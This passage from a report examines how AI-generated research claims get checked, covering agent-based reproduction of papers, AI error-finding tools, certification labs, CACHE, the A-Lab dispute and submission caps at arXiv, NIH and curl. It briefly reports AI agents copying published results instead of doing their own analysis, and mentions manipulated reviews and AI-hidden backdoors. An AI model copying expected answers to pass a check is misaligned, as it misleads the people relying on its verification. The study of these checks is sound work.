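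Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. On the ten impossible tasks, Codex scored 60% with this prompt, down from 90% with the paper but not the prompt. Claude Code scored 70% with the prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues compare that with its perfect score when it had only the files, but the fairer comparison is with the 63.3% it scored with the paper but not the prompt, because the agents had the paper in this test too. Access to the published results seems to have lowered Claude Code's score, and the prompt made no clear difference.

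As a rough calculation, suppose that 150 of 1,000 papers cannot be reproduced, which is close to the Institute for Replication's rate. Given the papers, Claude Code would pass about 680 of the 850 sound ones. If it handled the bad papers as it did the ten impossible tasks, it would also pass about 55 of those. About 7% of the passed papers would then be bad, compared with 15% before the check. Given only the files, it would pass about 660 sound papers and no bad ones. Ten tasks are too few to settle the exact figures, but in this example hiding the published results means passing only about 20 fewer sound papers.

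The Replication Engine that Brodeur and Barbarioli proposed could easily do this if its designers withheld the published results from the agent that runs the code.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) went further and hid the original code too. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, an agent receives the data and a description of the methods, writes its own analysis and fills in a blank copy of each results table. Ordinary software then compares the numbers. Like Valsorda's test of the curve seeds, this is a more independent check than rerunning the original code.

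AI agents tried to reproduce 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85% to 91% of the time, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the original's margin of error. However, when the same agent analyzed the same paper again, 25% to 32% of its estimates moved by more than that margin, so one failed attempt to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

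Mismatches most often arose because the paper had left something out. One paper omitted which code in the data stood for Democrats, and one agent guessed wrong. An AI system traced the causes, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they reviewed, so the ranking of causes is tentative. It is consistent with the cancer project, where checkers also spent much of their effort recovering details the authors knew but had not written down.

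Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, suggests that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would make the diagram once, and every later checker would save time. Ma has built a prototype but has not measured how much time it saves.

### AI systems that look for errors

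Finding a mistake in a manuscript is harder than rerunning its code, because nobody tells the checker where to look. Achim cites a recall of 21% for current AI (the share of errors it finds) and concludes that AI is far better at generating plausible claims than at verifying them.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21.1% of the errors, though that figure is now old. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a human would have had to read about 16 reports to find each match.

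A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They tested a Google system called PAT on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. PAT splits a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. A final agent then combines the reports and searches the web for invented references. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, or 89.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading each paper once without these extra steps, found 16.

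Jayaram and colleagues put these scores in a table beside the 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT's errors, including duplicated images, and o3 was already much better at equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts. Google also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. There has clearly been progress, but nobody has run the 2026 systems on the whole of SPOT under the original rules.

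Google also did not report how many false complaints PAT made on these papers. The best available hint comes from surveys at two computer-science conferences that offered PAT to authors before they submitted. About 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other said the comments were mostly or entirely factual, but more than 90% at both found the tool helpful. At the machine-learning conference, 35% said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

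Fewer than one in five of the roughly 4,700 submissions led to a survey response, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a tool that finds serious errors in a substantial share of papers before anyone else reads them is useful because it lowers the share of wrong proposals in circulation. It is not independent checking, though, since the authors decide what to do with the comments and nobody else has to see them.

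These tests also involve honest mistakes. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated reviews can be too lenient and that people can manipulate them. We cannot infer from a high score on SPOT how PAT would do on a paper written to get past it, or on code in which an AI system had hidden a backdoor.

Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI will close the gap between generating and checking. The more convincing one is that paper mills, which sell fake research, can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that checking is harder to scale than generation because someone must check every item separately. That is true of laboratories but less true of software like PAT, which reviewed thousands of papers in two conference cycles.

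### Shared blind spots

An AI checker's benchmark score can greatly overstate how much the checker adds when reviewing a similar model's work. The errors in SPOT came from human authors. For AI-generated work, the relevant measure is how many errors the checker catches that the generator missed.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of proofs and can recognize 90 of them on a second reading. Its developer has it reread and correct the proofs before releasing them, so 10 errors remain. A second copy of the model would score 90% on a test containing all 100 errors, but it might catch none of the remaining 10. A weaker checker that finds half of all errors, whether or not the model can recognize them, would catch 5.

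SPOT offers some evidence that models have blind spots of this kind. On a single attempt, o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of finding every error, four attempts would have found about 56%, but they found 37.8%. The model found some errors on one attempt and missed them on the next, and more attempts help with those, but there were other errors it hardly ever found.

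Duplicated images were the clearest case. In four attempts, o3 found none of the 27 in SPOT, while GPT-4.1, a much weaker checker overall, found about 12. On these papers, adding GPT-4.1 after o3 would have helped more than running o3 again.

Knowing who developed two models is a poor guide to whether they have the same weaknesses. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, switching to another company's model will add less independence as models improve.

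Physical tests and formal proof checkers avoid most of this problem because they do not rely on a language model's judgment. Where neither is practical, a funder could copy the repeat measurements from Gujarat by having people retest a random sample of the AI-generated proposals that an AI checker had passed, without seeing its verdicts. If 5% of the passed proposals were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 wrong ones, enough to tell a good checker from one that mostly agrees with the generator.

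## Operating records: certification laboratories, blind challenges and cloud labs

Several institutions already test samples or predictions that outsiders submit, and some have done so for decades. Most of their work predates the surge in AI-generated proposals, but they have had to solve the same practical problems, such as how to stop submitters from reporting only favorable results.

### Certifying solar cells and nanomedicines

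A group that thinks it has built a record solar cell sends it to one of a few recognized laboratories, such as Fraunhofer ISE in Germany or NREL in Colorado (renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025). NREL's widely used chart of record efficiencies includes only results that a recognized laboratory has confirmed. Depending on the laboratory, the developer pays a fee or a public research budget covers the cost.

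A solar cell's efficiency is the electrical power it produces divided by the power of the light falling on it. Technicians keep the cell at 25°C under light of a standard spectrum and intensity, and vary the voltage to find the highest power. Small errors matter when a new record beats the old one by a fraction of a percentage point. If a cell has an area of 1.00 square centimeter and its makers use 0.95 in the calculation, they get an efficiency of 26.3% instead of 25%.

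Some errors are harder to spot, such as those in tests of solar cells made of perovskites, a newer class of material. The measured power of these cells can depend on whether the voltage is rising or falling during the test. A developer could choose the higher figure without realizing that neither was reliable. Certifying laboratories now let the cells' output settle before recording it.

Developers accept all this because journals, investors and rivals expect an outside measurement. But the developer chooses which cell to send, usually the best of many, and the certificate does not show whether the cell will last ten years on a roof.

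In 2004, the National Cancer Institute worked with NIST and the Food and Drug Administration to set up the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, which tests tiny particles that might carry cancer drugs. Developers apply to send in a material, and testing is free for those accepted. The laboratory's scientists measure the particles' size, charge and purity, then test them on blood and cells, and finally on animals. The full series takes about a year. The laboratory has tested several hundred materials in two decades, or at most a few dozen a year.

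More than a third of the samples contained endotoxin, a bacterial contaminant that causes fever and inflammation. A developer who did not know about it might have blamed the particle for making animals ill and abandoned a good idea. An AI system that designs better particles would not prevent the contamination, because it happens when people make the material.

### Blind challenges

Some organizers set a problem and test everyone's answers in the same way, instead of waiting for samples. CASP, the best-known example, has asked teams every two years since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins. The organizers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

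CASP's main score averages the percentages of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true positions (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). A prediction with percentages of 40, 60, 80 and 100 would score 70. In 2020, when about 100 groups took part, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recommends similar contests for AI methods in physics.

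CASP can be cheap because other laboratories have already done the experiments. Even so, in August 2025 its organizers warned that it might have to close because its grant from the National Institutes of Health had run out.

CACHE, which began in December 2021 (*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, 2026), has to produce its own answers by experiment. Its organizers name a protein involved in a disease and ask teams to predict which small molecules will bind to it. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Applicants score one another's methods without knowing whose they are, and the organizers invite the top 25. Each team then chooses up to 100 molecules from a supplier's catalog, and the organizers buy and test them. Teams whose molecules bind can choose up to 50 close relatives for a second round, which guards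 against a spurious result from a single bad batch.

The results of the third challenge and Li, Ackloo and colleagues' *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) show that few of the predictions have held up.

| | CACHE #1 | CACHE #3 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease | Part of Nsp3, a coronavirus protein |
| Teams | 23 | 23 |
| Molecules tested in the first round | 1,955 | 1,739 |
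| First-round molecules that bound | 73 (3.7%) | 28 (1.6%) |
| Teams successful at the end | 7 | 7 |

In the first challenge, the median team found two binders, the best team found 11 and some found none, according to *Cache*, a paper by one of the teams. The paper gives the usual success rate of laboratory screening as 0.01% to 0.14%, so the predictions were far better than testing molecules blindly. But a molecule could count as a binder even if it bound weakly. The molecules that Li and colleagues confirmed in two kinds of test did bind weakly, and a chemist would have to improve them a great deal to make a drug.

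The third challenge also shows how misleading a single test can be. The organizers ran a quick fluorescence test on all 1,739 molecules and selected 302, some only because their readings were ambiguous. They repeated the test at several concentrations, then tested 166 molecules with a second method that detects binding without fluorescence. Only 28 passed. If the organizers had stopped after the first test and called all 302 binders, they would have been wrong about roughly nine in ten. The second method helped because it was unlikely to produce the same errors as the first.

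The organizers also missed some real binders. They soaked every molecule into crystals of the protein and used X-rays to find 44 of them in place. When they retested those 44, three that had failed earlier bound measurably, but there was no time to include them in the second round.

Some of the testing was avoidable. The organizers had asked for molecules without carboxylic acids, a chemical group that can cause trouble in cells, yet 15% of the submissions had one. Simple software could have rejected these roughly 260 molecules before anyone made them. The organizers had also asked for new chemical designs, but 27 of the 28 binders imitated the same part of the protein's natural partner that known molecules already imitated.

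CACHE comes close to fully independent checking. The organizers choose the target, buy the molecules, run the tests and release all the data, so a team cannot hide its failures. But the low cost depends on limiting teams to molecules that the supplier knows how to make, which would exclude many of the stranger designs an AI system might invent.

### The A-Lab and GNoME disputes

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes materials and checks whether each attempt succeeded. Robots mix and heat powders, then scan the product with X-rays, which a crystal scatters in a characteristic pattern. Software compares this pattern with the one expected from the target material to check whether the attempt worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the laboratory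 had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data for these compounds and two more that the A-Lab had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new.

The main problem was disorder, in which two elements share the same places in a crystal at random. This is common in real samples, but a computer prediction puts each element in its own place. Chemists already knew the disordered versions of many of the targets. An ordered crystal may produce extra peaks in its X-ray pattern, but these can be too faint to see when the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, as iron and cobalt do. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

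They also objected to how the A-Lab reached its verdicts. Known compounds, or a mixture of them, may fit an X-ray pattern as well as the expected crystal does, so a checker has to try those explanations before accepting the expected crystal.

In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The A-Lab team had reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had assessed the work. The team stood by 36 of its 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

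The 36 successes are compatible with Leeman and colleagues' conclusion that nothing was new. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the targets. In most cases the robots may well have made something close to what the team asked for. That is an achievement for an automated laboratory, but a company looking for a material nobody had made before would still have been misled.

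The experiments took 17 days. The critics submitted their analysis about two months after the paper came out, and the correction took more than two years. The critics could work quickly because they had the X-ray data and knew what to look for. Their check required expert time. Another robotic laboratory running the same software would probably have repeated the mistake.

The GNoME dispute concerned predictions that mostly had not reached a laboratory. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals, and it identified a smaller set as the most stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined part of that set. Many of the first 250 entries had metal atoms arranged in a neat order that was unlikely to occur in reality, according to Silicon Republic. Cheetham and Seshadri considered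 the method sound and expected the 384,870 compositions to include some strikingly new compounds, but they had yet to find one (404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*). By 2025 other critics were calling for a retraction because they believed many of the crystals were duplicates, according to a news report reproduced in a Motley Fool forum post.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that Cheetham and Seshadri were judging a list of predictions, not the A-Lab's products. But the two disputes have the same technical cause, because a prediction that ignores disorder can mislead both the list's users and a laboratory that tests it.

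Di Gianluca and colleagues independently tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, by melting the ingredients together. Physics calculations produced many of these predictions, and machine learning has greatly expanded such databases. Three of the 34 (9%) were new compounds with a predicted structure. Ten were disordered, and 11 separated into a mixture of other substances.

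Even these careful checkers first mistook some known compounds for new ones. They found the earlier reports of three compounds only in a later, more thorough search. One of the three was in the main database of known crystals, but another database had labeled it "theoretical".

Other groups' success rates vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried, all from a family that chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15. A funder therefore can't use the number of predictions alone to estimate how many laboratories it needs.

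A simple filter might have raised the success rate. For each of the 34 target compounds, Di Gianluca and colleagues report a computer model's estimate of the probability of disorder, based only on the chemical formula. The estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and 20% or less for the three new compounds. Rejecting every target above 50% would have removed at least 14 of the 34 and raised the success rate from 9% to at least 15%. That cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other compounds.

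### Running an automated laboratory

Automated laboratories still need people when something breaks. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop work overnight. A graduate student then gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The magazine still puts the laboratory's pace at about 100 times a human researcher's.

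Laboratories reach the highest speeds by repeating one kind of experiment. Recursion, a drug company, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, all of which treat cells and photograph them. In a trial by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a laboratory-automation company, an AI agent ran more than 36,000 reactions, each using a different recipe for the same process of making proteins without living cells. It cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

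Robots can do a much narrower range of experiments than one would infer from these numbers. James Zou told Hall that automation mostly covers some chemistry and that animal work is much harder, which fits the experience of working biologists. In *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, Carroll (2026) lists procedures from his doctoral research that machines can now do at scale, such as copying genes and putting them into bacteria, but many others were one-off jobs. He once had to buy a fresh coconut at a supermarket because something in coconut water helped his plant cells recover, and commercial processing destroyed it. A cloud lab could copy genes for thousands of customers, but hardly anyone would build a robot for a one-off job like this.

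Written instructions are another obstacle. A protocol written for a technician might include the step "stir thoroughly", but a robot has to be given a speed and a duration. A team at Stanford University has a $20 million federal grant to develop shared standards for turning such instructions into steps that machines can follow. These standards would help independent checkers a lot, since missing details slowed the cancer-biology project.

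Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, propose writing each experiment as a short specification that software checks before the instruments start. They tried this in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. A second laboratory could run the same specification, which is close to what a replication team needs. They also explain that a laboratory is harder to run than a data center because instruments drift out of calibration and restarting the program can't undo a contaminated sample.

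Two laboratories could therefore follow identical instructions and still get different results. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2025), in *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*, warn that differences in calibration between sites cause systematic errors that current systems can't correct automatically. A network could measure these errors by sending every site the same reference sample once a month, which would use little instrument time. Without this check, a failed replication might only show that one machine was miscalibrated.

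Demand for general-purpose automation is uncertain. Ginkgo's cloud lab was getting a handful of new inquiries a day in 2026, but that doesn't measure how many became paid experiments or how often the machines were busy. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* describes expensive robots sitting unused in biology laboratories. This evidence is anecdotal, but idle time can greatly increase the cost of each test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a $47 million Ginkgo system as part of the Genesis Mission. If the system lasts ten years and runs 100,000 tests a year, the purchase price will add $47 to each test. At 10,000 tests a year, it will add $470.

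Large user facilities, by contrast, have too little capacity to meet demand. Scientists often request two or three times as much time on a popular X-ray beamline as the facility can offer, and a committee decides who gets it. Spare robots don't shorten the wait for a beamline.

### Waits that more machines cannot shorten

Extra machines let a laboratory test more samples at once, but they don't make each test finish sooner. Di Gianluca and colleagues heated their best samples at 1,000°C for a week. An investigation that needs five such steps, each depending on the result of the one before, will take at least five weeks, however many furnaces the laboratory has.

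Suppose a test takes one year and has a two-year queue. Doubling the number of laboratories reduces the total wait from three years to two, but adding more can never reduce it below the year the test takes. If a company will wait only six months, shorter queues will not stop it from using the proposal untested.

Medicine has the longest waits. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and volunteers are scarce. Tomašev and colleagues note that trouble recruiting and keeping patients often delays trials or ends them early. AI could make this worse by proposing treatments for smaller and smaller groups of patients. If 3,000 eligible people volunteer each year and each trial needs 300, only ten trials a year can fill their places, even if a government builds more clinics.

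Raw materials can also limit testing. Tests of new magnets may need neodymium or dysprosium, and a few suppliers control most of the market for these metals. In particle physics, testing an AI-generated theory may require time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, and another comparable facility would take many years to build.

Scientists can avoid some of these waits by using old data or simulations, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that neither can replace experiments. Hospital records can show that patients on a drug did better without showing that the drug caused the improvement. Simulations are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding designs that exploit their flaws. A battery design might score well only because the simulation leaves out a reaction that would ruin the battery.

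Slow tests can also be hard to interpret. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A cell test that suggests a molecule is safe doesn't show what the molecule would do in a liver, so one proposal may need several slow tests in a row.

### Prices, lead times and missing failures

CACHE provides rare data on the price of a simple test. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* reports that in the second round of CACHE's first challenge, each team could choose up to 75 molecules or spend up to $10,000, whichever limit came first. A team that reached both limits would have spent about $133 a molecule. Repeating one experiment in the cancer-biology project cost about 400 times as much.

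The $133 covers testing one molecule, and probably leaves out most of the cost of staff and instruments. Finding a molecule that binds takes many tests. The first challenge tested about 27 molecules for each first-round binder, and the third tested about 62. At $133 per molecule, that comes to roughly $3,600 and $8,300 per binder. Neither figure includes testing whether the binder is safe or does anything useful in a cell.

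The tests were cheap, but the results were slow to arrive. The first challenge's preliminary results came in March 2023, 15 months after launch (CACHE, 2023). Li and colleagues' paper reached its final form in October 2024, nearly three years after launch. CACHE planned to start a new challenge every four months, according to Fierce Biotech's *Open science contest uses AI to ID possible hits for Parkinson's*. At that rate, it would need money and staff for about four challenges at once even to reach preliminary results on each. Michael J. Fox's research foundation helped pay for the first challenge because it dealt with Parkinson's disease. A challenge for a protein without a wealthy sponsor might take much longer to arrange.

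Checking has worked best where people agreed in advance on what to measure and had a reason to accept the result. Solar-cell developers want the certificate, and CACHE's teams agree to the rules before they see any results. The A-Lab had plenty of robots, but its critics defined a new material differently. A government could settle such definitions at very little cost before buying instruments.

These institutions' records may overstate how well a new one would do, because they are the ones that lasted. Suppose ten cloud labs open, and seven close after keeping their machines busy 20% of the time, while the other three survive and keep theirs busy 80% of the time. Someone who studied only the survivors would expect 80% from a new laboratory, but the average for all ten is 38%. Ginkgo tried several other businesses, including engineering yeast for fragrances, before it concentrated on laboratory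 robotics.

The same bias affects what laboratories test. Developers send NREL their best cells, and the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory chooses among applicants. AI research is also biased because scientists rarely publish their failures. McGreivy and his adviser reviewed 76 papers that reported AI beating standard methods for simulating fluids, and found that 60 had compared it with a weak baseline.

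A funder could correct for some of this by requiring every facility it supports to report its idle hours, failed runs, waiting times and rejected applications, and by publishing the figures for facilities that close. NSF could begin with its 20 new cloud laboratories, before anyone knows which will succeed.

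## Attempts to limit generation and what followed

In the invented laboratory, halving the number of proposals prevents more unchecked use than doubling the tests, but only if the blocked proposals disappear. Organizations have tried limits at four points. Volume caps restrict how much one person may submit. An organization can stop inviting submissions, for example by no longer paying for them. Test-first rules let people generate as much as they like but forbid them to sell or use a product without test data. AI companies can develop or release models more slowly, which affects everything those models would have produced.

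Only rules that require testing before use directly address the use of unchecked proposals. The other limits mostly protect the people who have to read submitted proposals, or delay the tools that generate them.

### Caps on submissions

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, the papers that researchers post before peer review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From October 1, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. It calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

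Submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

One month of data can't settle whether the cap worked, although the increase looks like failure. October's total was 4.4% above September's, but October is a day longer, and papers per day rose by only about 1%. Submissions had also been growing by nearly 3% a month for two years, so about 41,500 would have been normal in October without a cap.

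Seasonal variation may matter more than either. arXiv's monthly statistics show about 24,000 submissions in October 2024, roughly a sixth more than in the month before. The same percentage increase in 2026 would have meant about 47,000 submissions, so by that comparison the cap kept out some 5,000 papers. But a single earlier year is a poor guide to the usual October increase. A better test would compare several months with the same months in previous years and look separately at people who used to submit more than two papers a month, since the cap directly restricts only them.

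The total number of papers may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. If those authors now submit fewer papers while everyone else submits more, the total could rise even as the moderators' work gets easier. Support tickets and waiting times would show that better than the total would.

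The cap is easy to get around because it counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors take turns submitting, which would let a group of ten send in 20 papers a month. arXiv could prevent this by counting each paper against all its authors, but then a prolific professor could use up a student co-author's allowance.

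Avasthi (2026) objects that a paper mill can rotate submitters too, so the cap mainly hurts honest people. One of her examples is a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. The harm there is small, because the third paper waits until the next month at most. The harm is larger for someone who produces three good papers every month, because 12 would be waiting after a year. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's submissions for the month.

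Avasthi would rather screen submissions with AI and prioritize papers that link their claims to raw data, code and instrument records. That would save checkers' time without turning away productive authors, but arXiv would first have to build the tools, whereas the cap took effect the day arXiv announced it.

It was also the latest of several restrictions. Gault reports that over the previous year arXiv had stopped accepting some kinds of computer science paper, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened people who submit AI slop with a one-year ban. September 2026 still set a record, so the earlier rules did not stop the growth, though they may have kept out many papers.

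None of this is much evidence about the use of unchecked claims. arXiv's moderators do not peer-review papers, so a paper they accept is still untested, and an author who exceeds the cap can post the same paper on a website. People can act on the paper's claims in either case.

The National Institutes of Health set its own cap a year earlier. Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year. NIH explained in its notice that some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round and that AI tools could make this more common. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed.

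NIH acknowledged that few investigators submit more than six applications a year, so the cap can noticeably reduce reviewers' workload only if those few submit a great many. The first full calendar year under the rule is 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect from annual totals. Even a large drop in applications would be hard to attribute to the cap, because NIH's budget and priorities also changed during this period.

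Under the NIH cap, an investigator with seven good ideas now has to hold one until January or take it to another funder. NIH already reviews applications before it funds the work, so the cap saves reviewers' time but prevents little use of unchecked proposals.

### Ending a reward for reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019 it had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

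Then people began sending in long, plausible AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for at least half an hour. At those rates, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability, compared with about ten before.

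According to LWN, the maintainers tried milder measures first. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On January 31, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports, about two weeks after Stenberg drafted the change.

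| Period | Arrangement | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Bounty | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty | Roughly one every two days | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No bounty, new reporting site | Far fewer | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | No bounty, old reporting site | More than one a day | 15–16% |
| One week in October 2026 | No bounty, old reporting site | About ten a day | No figure |

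Ending the bounty seemed to work for a month, but curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne, a site for security researchers, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg wondered at the time whether the reports had stopped only because people had not yet found where to send them. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by late spring, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

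The reports were also much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the change began in March, and daily.dev's summary of the post gives the new confirmation rate as 15% to 16%. Asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other large projects reported the same improvement in a poll he ran, which supports his explanation over the possibility that ending the bounty had reduced the incentive to send junk.

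The bounty does not fully explain the earlier surge in reports either. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in the year curl's reports rose sharply. Stenberg suspected the reward was a big part of the cause but could not say why curl suffered more than the others.

The decision to stop paying cost little and took about two weeks, but it did not keep the volume down for long. The biggest change was in the kind of reports a limit would keep out. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since spring, and that the hundreds of recent reports had all involved AI to some extent and were typically accurate. Turning people away mostly saves time when 95% of reports are not real vulnerabilities, but when the reports are accurate, it leaves known flaws in software that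 billions of devices already run, and attackers can use the same AI tools to find them.

The project then tried a pause, accepting no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Anyone who found a flaw had to hold on to it until August. Stenberg later judged the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while" (2026, *What the bliss taught us*). It gave a small team under heavy strain a rest they needed, but it did not reduce the flow of reports for long. By mid-October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026.

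The curl project also couldn't refuse to deal with minor flaws. Vulnerabilities get public identifiers under an international scheme called CVE. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if curl declines to issue an identifier for a real vulnerability, the person who found it can appeal and another organization will issue it. Curl would then still have to do the work, but someone else would have written the description.

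Instead, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since October 26, so that outsiders can help assess them and check the fixes. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. The change effectively adds checking capacity, but Stenberg admits that it also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

That month the project also lowered its limit on open proposed code changes to two per contributor. This cap suits the purpose better than a monthly quota. A contributor whose changes are good and quick to review can still submit many in a month, while someone who sends in code they do not understand has to sort out the first two before sending more. The cap applies whether or not the contributor used AI, so nobody has to prove how the code was written.

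Around the same time, curl asked for more AI-generated reports by joining a service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws. On November 5, the project received an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg reasoned that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

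Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. In that last case, the AI system proposed replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. A maintainer who applied the fix without checking it could have sent a new vulnerability to every user who updated. A person prevented this by reading the report. A limit that kept out the whole batch would have prevented it too, but would have left five real vulnerabilities and 36 bugs for someone else to find.

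### No data, no market

Chemicals regulation has the longest record of requiring people to test first. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, came into force on June 1, 2007. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety information before selling it. Larger quantities require more tests.

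This kind of limit should reduce unchecked use most reliably, because chemists may still invent any number of molecules and the rule applies only when a company wants to sell one in quantity. But introducing it took many years. The European Commission set out the plan in 2001, and the law gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register chemicals already on sale, depending mainly on the quantity. People therefore went on using some substances without the required data for 11 years after the law took effect.

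In its 2018 review of the law, the Commission estimated that registration for the first two deadlines cost roughly €2.5 billion. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

The data were often incomplete. Before issuing a registration number, the European Chemicals Agency checks that a company has supplied each required item, but not whether the science is sound. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of registrations more closely. About three quarters of those it examined this way in 2018 lacked important safety information. The agency tends to choose registrations that look doubtful, so the rate for all registrations was probably lower, but companies were clearly selling many chemicals without the legally required data. The EU has since raised the minimum to 20%.

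REACH also leaves companies to produce their own evidence, and a registration can be complete without containing any independent check. Companies choose and pay the laboratories, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

There is less evidence that the law blocked research, because it exempts quantities under a tonne and lets companies apply for a five-year exemption for larger amounts used in product development. Companies registered fewer substances than the roughly 30,000 the Commission had expected. The shortfall may include useful chemicals that weren't worth the cost of testing and others that never sold in quantities that required registration, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

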